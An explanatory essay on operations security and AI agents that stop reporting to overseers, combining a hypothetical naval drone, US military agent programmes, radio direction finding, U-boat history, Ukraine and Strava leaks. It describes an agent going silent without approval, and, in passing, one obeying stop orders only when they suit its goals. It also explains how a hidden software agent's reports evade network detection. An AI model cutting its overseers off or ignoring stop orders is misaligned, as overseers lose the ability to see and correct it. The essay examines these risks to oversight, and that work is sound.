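# Operations Security as a Reason for an AI Agent to Stop Reporting to Its Overseers

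## Background: what military AI agents report, to whom, and why secrecy matters

Operations security (OPSEC) means keeping an adversary from working out military plans by piecing together small, observable signs. A unit's radio reports can be such signs, so forces sometimes stop sending them. An AI agent (a system built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with limited human input) could have the same reason to stop reporting. But people oversee an agent mainly through its reports.

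Suppose a navy puts an AI agent in charge of a small uncrewed boat and sends the boat to watch a harbour on a hostile coast. Every ten minutes the boat transmits a short burst by satellite to a control room. On the second night the bursts stop. In the last one, the agent writes that patrol craft are searching the area, that another report could reveal the boat, and that it will resume reporting when the patrol has gone. Nobody ordered it to stop. The agent may well be right about the patrol, but the officers in the control room do not know whether there is one, whether the boat is still outside the harbour, or whether it would turn back if they told it to.

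The US Army is interested in AI agents that rarely report back. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) uses documents obtained by The Intercept to describe a plan for agents that would hack adversaries' computers. The agents would report to the Army as little as possible and hide whatever they had to send, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Under the plan, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, people would choose the silence beforehand. This is an authorised silence if a competent commander approves it and sets limits to it. The agent on the hypothetical boat chose silence without approval, which is a self-imposed silence.

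The argument for self-imposed silence is that anything an agent transmits may help an adversary find it or guess its mission, so an agent ordered to keep its mission secret should stop all transmissions, including reports to the people who supervise it.

### What an agent reports, and who reads it

Telemetry is the data a system sends about itself. An ordinary drone mostly sends its position and condition. An AI agent can also send an account of what it did, a log of the commands it gave to other software, and records of its reasoning, meaning the text the model produced while working out what to do.

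| Telemetry | What it contains | Who uses it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Coordinates, course and speed; for an agent that lives in software, the machine it is running on | The commander, to direct the mission and keep friendly forces from firing on it; the safety monitor, to check that it is inside its permitted area |
| System health | Fuel or battery, faults, quality of the radio link | The commander, to judge whether the mission can go on; the developer, to diagnose faults |
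| Actions | What the agent did and when | The commander, the safety monitor and, later, the auditor |
| Tool calls | Each command to a sensor, autopilot or program, with the result that came back | The safety monitor, to catch a forbidden command; the auditor and the developer, to reconstruct events |
| Reasoning records | The model's working text between one action and the next | The safety monitor, to spot a bad plan before the agent carries it out; the auditor and the developer, to find out why it acted |

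The safety monitor in the table, which may be a person or a program, is meant to detect dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. The auditor later checks whether the agent followed its orders and the law. The developer is often a private company outside the chain of command, and is interested in faults that may recur in every copy of the model.

Some of these readers need their data sooner than others. A safety monitor who gets the reasoning record a week late can no longer prevent anything, while an auditor loses little by the wait. Reasoning records also take longer to send, because they can run to many pages, while a position is only a handful of numbers. An agent or commander trying to transmit less will probably drop the reasoning first and keep the position. The commander would then still be fairly well informed, but the safety monitor would have very little information.

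A system with several agents has more to report. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) outlines a generic system in which an orchestrator, the program that runs the main loop, splits a task among other agents, each of which makes its own tool calls. The system also keeps a memory across sessions and changes of watch, so an agent may behave differently a month after testers approved it. An auditor would want that memory as well as the log.

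In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships and decides for itself which ships, aircraft and submarine sensors to query to fill the gaps. An agent that asks other units for data gives them a reason to transmit too, which would complicate radio silence, though the scenario is about testing, not radio silence.

### Oversight as a loop

To oversee an agent, the people responsible for it must be able both to see what it does and to correct or stop it. An oversight channel is any path that lets them do either.

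*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a model from safety engineering. A controller, in this case the people in the control room, sends control actions to a controlled process, in this case the boat and the agent aboard it. Feedback returns to the controller through sensors. The controller chooses each action using a process model, which is its working picture of the state the process is in. When the feedback stops, the controller keeps making decisions from that picture even as it goes out of date.

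The method gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and the silent boat is open to every one of them:

- The controller fails to act when action is necessary. The agent has strayed into a neutral state's waters, and nobody recalls it because nobody knows.
- The controller acts when there is no need. The officers abort a mission that was going well.
- The action comes at the wrong time. The recall goes out an hour after it would have helped.
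- The action lasts for the wrong length of time. The officers hold the boat in place long after the patrol has left.

Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be particularly difficult with AI because people and machines work at such different speeds. A gap in reporting makes this worse, since an agent can take many steps in an hour.

The loop can also break when officers receive perfect telemetry but have no way to send an order, so they can see the agent failing but can't intervene. Even an order that arrives may not work. Barrett and colleagues describe a loss scenario in which an AI system's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it complies with control actions only when they do not interfere with its own goals. Such a system would ignore a stop order that conflicted with its goals, even if the radio link worked perfectly.

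It helps to treat the link as two channels, an inbound one that carries orders to the agent (new tasks, corrections, a recall, a stop) and an outbound one that carries telemetry back. The agent's case for silence concerns the outbound channel, because transmitting risks revealing the boat. A radio can receive without transmitting, so an agent in listen-only operation could still get a recall order.

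In practice, sending reports and receiving orders are often hard to separate. Many data links require the receiver to acknowledge each message, and an acknowledgement is itself a transmission. Richard and colleagues assign both directions to a single component, the operator interface, through which people delegate tasks, receive recommendations, observe and override. If an agent shuts that component down to avoid reporting, it can no longer receive an order to stop. Whether a system can stop transmitting and still receive orders depends on choices engineers make long before the mission.

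Having an operator at the other end of the link isn't enough either. Richard and colleagues argue that when systems are opaque, adapt and delegate, operators gradually lose their understanding of what the system is doing and have less time to step in. These problems exist even when every communication channel is open.

### OPSEC and emission control

OPSEC is the process of finding and protecting unclassified or observable signs from which an adversary could learn about friendly plans or forces. Locks, clearances and encryption protect the secrets themselves, while OPSEC covers what an outsider can work out without getting past any of them. The clue might be a supply order, a change of routine, or a burst of radio traffic from an empty stretch of sea. The usual US version has five steps, which the boat can illustrate.

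1. Identify critical information. For the boat, this is its position and the fact that anyone is watching the harbour at all.
2. Analyse the threat. Planners ask who wants that information and what equipment they have for getting it, such as patrol craft or radio receivers on the shore.
3. Analyse vulnerabilities. Planners look for the signs that the operation gives off. A satellite burst every ten minutes is one.
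4. Assess the risk. Planners weigh how likely the adversary is to pick up the sign, and how much harm would follow, against what a countermeasure would cost the mission.
5. Apply countermeasures. The boat could send shorter bursts, or irregular ones, or fewer, or none.

Silence is one of the countermeasures listed in the fifth step, and the fourth step requires someone to weigh its drawbacks. In military practice, a commander with a staff does this. The agent on the boat went through all five steps alone, and one of the drawbacks it had to weigh was the loss of its own supervision.

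Emission control (EMCON) is the selective use of radios, radars and other emitters so that commanders can still direct their forces while limiting detection by the enemy. Its strictest form is complete radio silence, which commanders order and lift by set procedures.

### Military AI agents in late 2026

How close this is to real operations depends on which agents armed forces have put into service, not just announced, and on whether those agents advise people or can do damage themselves. Most public information is American.

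The best-known programme, Agent Network, is for decision support. The Pentagon unveiled it on 25 June 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. It "does not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department called this a launch, but the same announcement promises testing "throughout development and fielding", so much of the system evidently had yet to be built. Its intended scope runs from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, according to Help Net Security. A person decides whether to strike, based on what the agents present.

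Army Cyber Command is further along in using agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for roles such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. The agents trained in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and then began work on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). In August, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, told an audience that it had not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. In October he said that none of the agents had strayed. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported that he also said a human remained in the loop for all of their work for now, and that he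 listed attacking networks among the command's missions, alongside securing and defending them.

*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised, and that the agents check in with a human team every day. It also gives Eubank's estimate that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If that is roughly right, each daily check-in covers about three months of human work, which is a lot to review in a day. These are a commander's statements about his own programme, and outsiders cannot check them, but they do show where the programme is going.

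Other developments concern access and organisation more than agents in the field. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put frontier models on its classified networks. Such agreements leave open what the models will do there. The article also reports that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had supported the deployment of hundreds of thousands of agents within five months of its introduction. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official admitted that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, and the outlet added that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Oversight is already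 stretched even for office agents, whose transmissions no adversary is hunting for.

Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, was still a proposal in December 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a new unified command needs authority from Congress, and the target for an initial capability is 1 October 2027. The command would oversee uncrewed weapons and vehicles, which may or may not carry agents like the one running the hypothetical boat. US policy on autonomous weapons has its own rules for systems that lose contact.

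None of these accounts describes a fielded agent that is built on an AI model and has authority to fire a weapon. ECHOTRIBBLE comes closest, because the agent itself would be the weapon. Contractors learned that "neutralizing" a target could mean disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the system. The project page also required the tool to work with minimal human oversight. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Army has chosen a bid, but as of October there was no public sign of a working tool.

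The Army wants silence from only some of its agents. For IRON, a system to detect network threats, it asked for a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, DefenseScoop reported. The difference makes sense because a defensive agent reports across a network that the Army runs, where an adversary has little chance to see the traffic, while an ECHOTRIBBLE agent would have to send its report out of an adversary's machine.

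## How a transmission reveals its sender

An adversary can locate the sender of a radio report without reading it. A radio emits energy that anyone in range with a suitable receiver can detect. Encryption hides a message's content but not this energy, so the boat off the hostile harbour is just as easy to locate when its reports are encrypted. In *If You Transmit, You Are Targetable*, an article for US Army leaders, Bartlett complains that soldiers learn to operate their radios without learning this.

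### From a signal to a strike

Listeners first detect a transmission by sweeping a receiver across a range of frequencies and flagging any signal that stands out from the background noise. The longer a radio transmits, the more likely a receiver is to be on its frequency at the right moment, which is why Bartlett considers a five-minute situation report dangerous.

Direction finding then locates the transmitter. A direction finder compares the signal at several antennas to work out the bearing it came from. One bearing gives only a line on the map, but a second receiver elsewhere gives another, and the transmitter is near where the two lines cross. A bearing that is off by two degrees misses by 3.5 km at a range of 100 km and by 14 km at 400 km. Receivers with very accurate clocks can instead compare when the signal reached each of them. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so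 tiny differences in arrival time are enough to locate the transmitter.

The pattern of signals also helps the enemy decide whether the transmitter is worth attacking. Major J. R. Jenkins, writing on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the example of a brigade command post, which has wideband and narrowband systems and several specialised radios that a lower headquarters would lack. That mix alone sets it apart. Intelligence agencies keep catalogues for this purpose. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), US agencies constantly update the "electromagnetic order of battle" of potential enemies, which is roughly a list of who uses which emitters. The boat's ten-minute bursts would stand out too, because they look more like the work of a scheduled machine than of a fishing crew.

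A strike requires a weapon within range and somebody willing to use it. Bartlett describes a headquarters that the enemy detects at 02:21 and locates at 02:24, with drones and artillery fire on the way by 02:28. He names no unit or place, so the timeline is an illustration, not evidence of how fast real armies act.

Besides radio, Jenkins lists heat, sound and appearance as things that can give a force away, and warns that a thermal blanket can leave a suspicious cold spot. Phones and fitness trackers can expose a force through stored location data, even if nobody intercepts a signal. A boat that stops transmitting is still visible to a patrol craft that comes close enough.

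### How far away an enemy can hear a small transmitter

To get a sense of the distances, suppose the boat transmits with 5 watts at 300 MHz, equally in all directions. The enemy's receiver has an equally simple antenna and can detect any signal of at least −110 dBm, or a hundred-trillionth of a watt. (dBm means decibels relative to a milliwatt, and every 10 dB down is a tenfold cut in power.)

Five watts is 37 dBm, so the signal can lose 147 dB on the way and remain detectable. In free space, with nothing in the way, the loss is:

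loss in dB = 32.4 + 20 log₁₀(distance in km) + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz)

The frequency term comes to 49.5 dB at 300 MHz. That leaves about 65 dB for distance, which corresponds to roughly 1,800 km.

No ship or aircraft could detect the boat from that far away, because the Earth would block the signal. Radio waves at 300 MHz travel in nearly straight lines, and the atmosphere bends them only slightly. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is approximately 4.12 times the square root of the receiver's height in metres. This is about 410 km for an aircraft at 10 km and about 23 km for a receiver on a 30-metre mast ashore, plus a few more kilometres for the height of the boat's own antenna. A satellite passing 500 km overhead, however, has a clear view and is well inside the 1,800 km.

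A modest cut in power may therefore achieve nothing. Free-space range falls with the square root of power, so a tenfold cut still leaves a range of 560 km, which is beyond the aircraft's horizon. A hundredfold cut reduces the range to about 180 km, and power then becomes the limit instead of the horizon.

| Situation | Free-space range | Range for an aircraft at 10 km altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 5 watts, as above | 1,800 km | 410 km |
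| Power cut tenfold | 560 km | 410 km |
| Power cut a hundredfold | 180 km | 180 km |
| 5 watts, but noise raises the detection threshold to −90 dBm | 180 km | 180 km |
| 5 watts, but the boat's antenna sends only a hundredth as much power towards the aircraft | 180 km | 180 km |
| 5 watts, and the enemy's antenna collects ten times as much power | 5,600 km | 410 km |

Noise helps hide the boat's signal, because a receiver near a busy port has to pick it out of heavy traffic and electrical interference. A directional antenna also helps, because it can point most of the energy at a satellite and leak only a little sideways. Engineers use this to build links that are hard to detect. The enemy can also use a directional antenna, which picks up signals from further away but only in the direction it is pointing, so it may miss a short burst from somewhere else.

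On land, terrain often matters more than any of this. Hills block the signal outright. Even over flat ground, the reflection from the surface partly cancels the direct wave, so the signal fades with the fourth power of distance instead of the square. With both antennas two metres above flat ground, the same 5-watt radio would be detectable at only about 9 km. Mounting the receiver on a drone increases the range again. An agent therefore needs to know where the enemy's receivers are and how high they are to judge whether its next report is dangerous, and it will often have to guess.

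### The U-boats

German submarines in the Second World War are the classic case of a force harmed by its own reports. Admiral Karl Dönitz directed them from a headquarters ashore. According to the Naval Submarine League, he concluded that he could gather a group of boats around a convoy by radio, using their sighting reports and the work of German codebreakers. According to a document in the U-boat Archive, the boats listened and reported on a shared frequency, and headquarters rebroadcast each report for any boat that had missed it. Headquarters also ordered the first boat in contact to send beacon signals so that the others could find it. This brought many submarines to one convoy, but it required the boat nearest the convoy's escorts to keep transmitting.

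The U-boats mostly used high-frequency radio, which the upper atmosphere reflects back to Earth. Their signals could therefore reach Germany from the far side of the Atlantic, but Allied stations far beyond the horizon could also pick them up. *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*, a US Navy history, describes how the Allies used this to locate U-boats. In January 1941, the seven direction-finding stations in the Atlantic area each took bearings independently. By the end of the war, more than forty American, British and Canadian stations were taking bearings. A "tip-off" system alerted all the stations at once when a U-boat transmitted, so that they could take bearings on the same brief signal. From 1942, ships also carried direction finders.

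In an order of 10 August 1943, the U-boat command put the error in bearings taken from shore at 50 to 60 miles. A circle of that radius covers roughly 8,000 to 11,000 square miles, which is far too large to bomb. But the command explained in the same order that Allied aircraft could fly to the area and find the submarine with radar. Dönitz had maintained that short coded signals would deny the enemy a precise bearing. He was partly right, but the Allies no longer needed one because their aircraft had radar.

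Direction finding showed where a boat had been when it transmitted, while codebreaking could show what the boat had reported or where control was sending it next. Codebreaking could expose even a boat that had kept silent, because control also sent its orders by radio. An agent in listen-only operation would face the same risk if the enemy could read its orders.

Direction finding became useful to the Americans before codebreaking did. *Ultra in the Atlantic* (Bray, 1994), an edited version of a secret US Navy history, describes direction finding as the only truly dependable source available in 1941. The British shared some recovered keys to Enigma, the German cipher machine, with American visitors early that year, but the US Navy did not read current U-boat messages until December 1942. Frequent reporting also helped the codebreakers, since Bray notes that a cipher is easier to break when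 more messages are sent in it.

How much credit each source deserves is still a matter of judgement. *High-Frequency Direction Finding in the Royal Navy* (Redgment, 1995) reports that information released in the mid-1970s led historians to give more weight to direction finding. The credit probably can't be divided cleanly, because decoded orders might send an aircraft to the right part of the ocean, a bearing might narrow the search, and radar might find the boat.

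The Germans saw part of the problem and kept tightening their rules. In December 1942, boats that had refuelled at sea had to move 30 miles away before reporting their fuel stocks. A standing order of January 1943 listed points to consider before sending any message, to cut unnecessary reports and shorten the rest. By June, a group of boats and the submarine U-488 had orders to refuel in radio silence and to send no beacon signal unless they had failed to meet after two days of searching. The August order added that a boat the enemy had already sighted or attacked should send its reports then, because it had less left to hide.

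All this reduced the number of signals, but the boats went on reporting, and technical remedies came late. From October 1943 boats could transmit on frequencies slightly away from the usual ones, but this caused the Allies little trouble until a more complicated version appeared in January 1945. A system called Kurier, on trial from August 1944, was much more promising. It sent about ten letters at around 600 words a minute, so a signal lasted roughly a fifth of a second. Allied stations never got a bearing on one, and *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence* concludes that Kurier would have left them helpless until they had built new equipment. It never got beyond experiments. The danger from reporting evidently depends a great deal on how a force reports, as well as how often.

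The U-boats could also receive orders without transmitting. Control repeated its traffic at very low frequency, which penetrates seawater, and one boat reported a strong signal while submerged at 60 feet in the Caribbean. But receivers can leak weak signals of their own, and in August 1943 the U-boat command banned certain types while it investigated whether the Allies were homing in on them. In October a captain suspected that an aircraft had found him just after he switched on a receiver. These suspicions don't prove that the Allies could track receivers, but an engineer designing a listen-only mode would want to check whether it emits a signal that others can detect.

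### Command posts and drone crews in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have used each other's emissions to find targets since 2022, with results that depended heavily on what other equipment they had. For *Ukraine at War*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Watling and Reynolds (2022) asked Ukrainian artillery crews how quickly the Russians returned fire. When a Russian drone had spotted the target, accurate fire arrived in three to five minutes. When the Russians had only a direction-finding result, or a detection by sound or artillery radar, the fire took about half an hour and was inaccurate. Half an hour is much longer than Bartlett's seven minutes between detection and attack, and a mobile unit could have left by then.

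Other accounts are more alarming. The trade publication Armada International reports that Russian forces can turn a located and identified signal into an artillery target within minutes, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* gives a range of three to 30 minutes for Russian targeting in general, and notes that a shell's flight alone takes 75 seconds over 25 km. These figures are compatible if the speed comes from combining sensors. Direction finding shows where to look, and another sensor finds the target. That sensor was aircraft radar in the Atlantic in 1943 and is usually a drone's camera in Ukraine.

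Command posts are obvious targets because they need so many radios. The Hudson Institute's *The Fall and Rise of Russian Electronic Warfare* says Russian forces used electronic warfare systems to guide artillery and rocket strikes after the front settled in 2022. According to the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, the Ukrainians used intercepted signals and eavesdropping against Russian targets, and carried out rapid long-range strikes on Russian command posts. The U.S. Army's *Lessons Learned from the Ukrainian Territorial Defense Forces* says Ukrainian command posts are usually two to five kilometres from the front, and recommends putting them in basements, partly because basements mask emissions.

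By 2025 the search had moved on to drone crews. A crew steering a drone by radio has to transmit throughout the flight, often from a position that a camera would struggle to find. Russia's Rubicon Centre, an elite drone organisation set up in August 2024, specialises in attacking such crews. *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes Rubicon's extensive use of electronic reconnaissance to find powerful drone antennas, and judges this "probably essential" to locating camouflaged teams. RFE/RL reports that Rubicon's radio reconnaissance helps it find drones and their operators.

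Rubicon's organisation fits this description. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) puts a standard detachment at 474 people on paper, including two radio-electronic reconnaissance teams. Those teams belong to a counter-drone group of only 29 people, so finding emitters takes up a small part of the unit, while most of its combat strength is in surveillance and strike drones. The institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) lists antennas, repeaters and satellite communication systems among the priority targets for Russian crews working up to 25 km beyond the Ukrainian front line. Ukrainian forces also target antennas. ABC17 News reports that a drone unit of Ukraine's 71st Jaeger Brigade released video of strikes on antennas and hideouts that it said belonged to Rubicon.

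Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also cite a report that Rubicon destroyed 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. That figure shows how dangerous the work has become, but it doesn't separate crews the Russians found by their radio emissions from crews a drone happened to see. The argument that emissions are a major cause of these losses rests more on what Rubicon looks for than on how many units it has destroyed.

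An AI agent aboard the drone would change the crew's situation, because a drone that can steer itself doesn't need a continuous control link. This is one of the main military attractions of autonomy. But because the agent can keep the drone working through a silence that would make an ordinary remotely piloted drone useless, its overseers can no longer be sure that a working drone is in contact with them.

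### An agent inside an enemy's network

A software agent on an adversary's computer also leaves traces when it reports. To contact its home server, the computer from which its operators direct it and collect what it finds, the agent has to send data through network equipment that the defender owns. This gives the defender an advantage over a navy searching for a boat. The horizon limits what the navy can detect, while a router or firewall at the edge of the network can record every connection that passes through it.

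Encryption hides the content of a report, but the defender can still see where it went, when it was sent and how much data it contained. An agent that reported every ten minutes would open 144 connections a day, and software that looks for regular intervals could pick them out. Irregular reports are harder to spot, and so are reports that pass through a popular cloud service, because they blend in with ordinary traffic. But a connection to an address that no other machine in the organisation contacts may look suspicious even if it happens only once.

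Discovery can also come much later than with radio. An unrecorded radio burst can't be examined afterward, but a connection log may be stored for months before an analyst learns which address to search for. The search then finds every machine that contacted that address. If several copies of an agent share one home server, a report from any of them can expose them all.

An agent can stop reporting and continue its mission only if it carries its model with it. Large AI models usually run in data centres, so an agent that relies on one might have to send each observation there and wait for the model's next instruction. Cutting that link would stop the agent. A smaller model could run on the compromised machine itself and work without the link, though its use of the processor and memory might reveal the agent.

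## How stored location data exposes forces: Strava in 2018 and since

Stored location data can expose soldiers, just as a stored connection log can expose a hidden software agent. The best-known case involves Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides. In January 2018 a student noticed that the company's public map of users' exercise also showed the outlines of military bases.

### The heatmap and what people found on it

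Strava published the map, its Global Heatmap, on 1 November 2017. It combined more than a billion activities from over 10 million people and highlighted the routes they used most. Strava left out activities that users had marked private and any part of a route inside a "privacy zone", a circle with a radius of up to a kilometre that a user could draw around a home or workplace. But users had to set up these zones themselves, according to The Register's *All your base are belong to us* (2018), and many soldiers evidently hadn't.

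The map was probably built from about 3 trillion location points, although some accounts give 13 trillion, including the student's and Huebsch (2017), *Strava’s new heat map uses 27 billion km of data*. Strava's press release, which a mountain biker, sspomer, reposted in full on launch day in *Strava Shows Their Multi-Discipline Global Heat Map*, gives 3 trillion points and 12 trillion pixels. The Register gives 3 trillion points and 13 trillion pixels, so the higher figure probably began as a count of pixels. The release also gives a total recorded time of 200,000 years, or about 6.3 trillion seconds. Three trillion points over that time is roughly one every two seconds, which is plausible for a sports watch, while 13 trillion would require about two every second, and most watches record at most one.

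Mountain bikers immediately saw a problem with Strava's activity map. On launch day, sspomer warned that it could lead people to trails that some riders want to keep secret or that landowners never approved. According to Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018), Nathan Ruser, who was studying international security at the Australian National University, was the first to notice that the map could also identify military sites.

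Ruser posted his findings on Twitter on 27 January 2018, and wrote that US bases were "clearly identifiable and mappable". His images showed activity around US forward operating bases in Afghanistan, Turkish patrols in Syria, and what may have been a guard's route in the part of Syria where Russian forces operated (Hsu, 2018, *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets*). That weekend, other people compared the heatmap with Google Maps and old news reports, and picked out a French base in Niger, an Italian one in Djibouti and suspected CIA sites. A journalist noticed faint signs of joggers on Woody Island, a disputed island in the South China Sea where China had stationed fighter jets.

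The bases stood out because the map showed so little other activity around them. One soldier's run would disappear among the millions of overlapping jogs in New York's Central Park, but on a remote base, Bellingcat explains, the map could show the path of a single soldier on patrol. In countries such as Syria and Afghanistan, most of the app's users were probably military personnel, so almost any bright line there was worth an analyst's attention.

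Hsu reports that other sources had already revealed many of the sites, and The Register pointed out that Google had a much clearer image of Pine Gap, an intelligence station in the Australian desert. But the heatmap showed which paths people used, which a satellite photograph of buildings does not. Ruser was especially worried about a track that looked like somebody's regular jogging route, because it revealed what analysts call a pattern of life, meaning where people go and how regularly. The map's data stopped in September 2017, so nobody could use it to follow a patrol in real time.

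### How Strava and the Pentagon responded

Strava first replied that the map was an "aggregated and anonymised view" of its users' activities and that it excluded anything private. Its chief executive, James Quarles, then acknowledged that soldiers and aid workers abroad may have drawn attention to sensitive places by sharing their location "in areas without other activity density".

Strava changed the map in March, road.cc reported. It limited the street-level view to registered users and said it would refresh the map monthly to remove data that users had since made private. It also stopped showing little-used places until several people had recorded activities there. This last change targeted the cause of the exposure, but it protects a lone jogger much better than a base, since even a small garrison may have several runners.

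In the Pentagon's first public response, reported in Garamone (2018), *DoD studying issue of fitness devices giving too much info*, a spokesman said the department was reviewing whether it needed more training or new policy, and advised personnel to use strict privacy settings. Defense Secretary James Mattis had ordered the review, according to the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu's *Strava Fitness App's Global Heatmap Reveals Sensitive Locations* (2018).

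On 3 August 2018, the Department of Defense's *Use of Geolocation-Capable Devices, Applications, and Services* (2018) banned personnel in designated operational areas from using geolocation features on any device, personal or government, with immediate effect. Commanders could make exceptions for personal devices after conducting a full threat-based OPSEC survey, and for government devices if the mission needed geolocation and they had considered the risks.

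An AI agent's telemetry is more like a government device's position reports than a soldier's jogging record, because the mission depends on it. Under the 2018 rules, a commander, not the person carrying the device, decides whether the mission's need for the data outweighs the risk.

### How harmless records become revealing

Suppose twenty soldiers at a desert outpost each run around the inside of the fence three times a week. One recording shows that somebody, perhaps a surveyor or an aid worker, ran in a loop in the desert. After a year there are more than 3,000 recordings. With nothing else for 50 km in any direction, they trace the outline of the base. If the recordings include times, they may also show when shifts change, and a sudden increase in running could mean reinforcements have arrived.

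Removing the runners' names does not prevent this. It hides who they are, but the secret is the location of the base, and every file still contains its coordinates. No single soldier gave much away, and none of them could have seen the combined picture from their own recordings, so a rule that relies on each person to judge whether their own data is sensitive will probably fail.

Users' names were often recoverable too. Strava let users create "segments", stretches of route with a public leaderboard of names and times. Researchers for DFRLab's *Data and Defense* matched segments with an online map of military sites and opened the profiles of people who had exercised there. Most had uploaded photographs, some of their families. The Guardian identified 50 service members stationed outside an Afghan airfield, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Fitness Tracking & Privacy*, and one researcher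 described tracking a French soldier from his deployment back to his home. Childs, Nolting and Das (2023) warn that an attacker could also use the anonymous map to infer where users live.

Following one person can lead an analyst to previously unknown places. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear nonproliferation, described a hypothetical case involving Taiwan. Chinese analysts would find a soldier who exercises at a known missile base, then watch his account as the army rotated him through other bases, some of them still secret.

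### The *Charles de Gaulle*

In March 2026, the French newspaper Le Monde found the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* using only the public Strava profile of one naval officer on the deployment. On 13 March he recorded a run of just over 7 km, which put him northwest of Cyprus and about 100 km from the Turkish coast, according to Bluewin's *Naval officer posts running workout*. His earlier runs made it possible to trace the ship back several weeks, to the coast of Normandy.

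According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), the journalists then found the carrier in a satellite image from the same day. Le Monde believed the officer had been running on either the carrier or one of its escorts. The Allies had used much the same two steps to hunt U-boats.

The deployment was public, and the commander of the carrier group had briefed reporters by video from the ship on the day of the run. The leak was serious because it gave a precise position soon enough to be useful to an attacker. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers almost 900 km in a day, so yesterday's position is of limited use. Bases don't move, so data that was months or years old could still expose them in 2018. The longer overseers can safely wait to learn an agent's position, the less a leak of that position is likely to matter, unless the agent keeps returning to the same place.

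GB News' *‘Beggars belief!’ Over 500 British troops expose their locations* (2026) describes a similar problem in Britain. An analysis by The i Paper found that one route inside a restricted area at the Faslane naval base revealed details that could identify the nuclear submarine a person served on.

### Location data for sale

Soldiers can also expose themselves without publishing anything. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers buy and resell these records. Each phone has an advertising ID, a number that lets a broker join records from different apps into a single trail.

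Wyden (2026), a letter from Senator Ron Wyden and 13 other members of the US Congress, recounts two demonstrations, neither by an enemy, that location data can expose military forces. In 2016 a contractor showed senior officers that he could follow phones from US special operations bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for US and allied forces. In 2024 journalists obtained a free sample from a US broker, with 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. They found 12,313 devices that seemed to have spent time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany.

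The letter, dated 28 May 2026, also disclosed that adversaries appeared to be using such data in a war. When lawmakers asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, about this, it answered that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil" US personnel. According to *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026), the command gave no further details, and the lawmakers had failed to get more.

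The command wrote "target or surveil" without identifying an adversary, an attack or a casualty, and "target" can mean choosing something to attack as well as attacking it. The lawmakers later gave a stronger account. Wyden and Harrigan (2026) write that the command confirmed that adversaries "have used commercial location data to target U.S. military personnel", and they do not mention surveillance. The command's original answer is still good evidence that adversaries use such data to look for American troops, but it does not establish that the data led to any particular strike.

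*US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026) summarises an August 2026 Sky News analysis that found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites across Central Command's region. Iran later attacked many of those sites. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, troops stopped posting runs in March and resumed in April, when their runs were concentrated around the barracks. In July, an attack on the base's housing killed three soldiers. In Bahrain, a Navy contractor who used the app moved to a hotel after Iran attacked his base, and the hotel was attacked a few days later.

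These cases fit the idea that Iran used the running data, but they would look much the same if it had not. Large bases have more runners and are also more attractive targets, so Iran would be likely to hit bases with many runners anyway. Barracks are also visible from above, and Iran had other sources. In July, the head of Central Command warned that Iran was using troops' own photographs and videos to judge its strikes and help choose targets. Better evidence would be an Iranian planning document, or a comparison showing that Iran struck bases with many Strava users more often than similar bases with few.

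Hsu mentions an older case, from 2007, in which Iraqi insurgents used location data embedded in photographs on social media to find US helicopters at an airbase, and destroyed four of them with mortars. In March 2018, Quarles said Strava was unaware of any physical attack connected with the heatmap.

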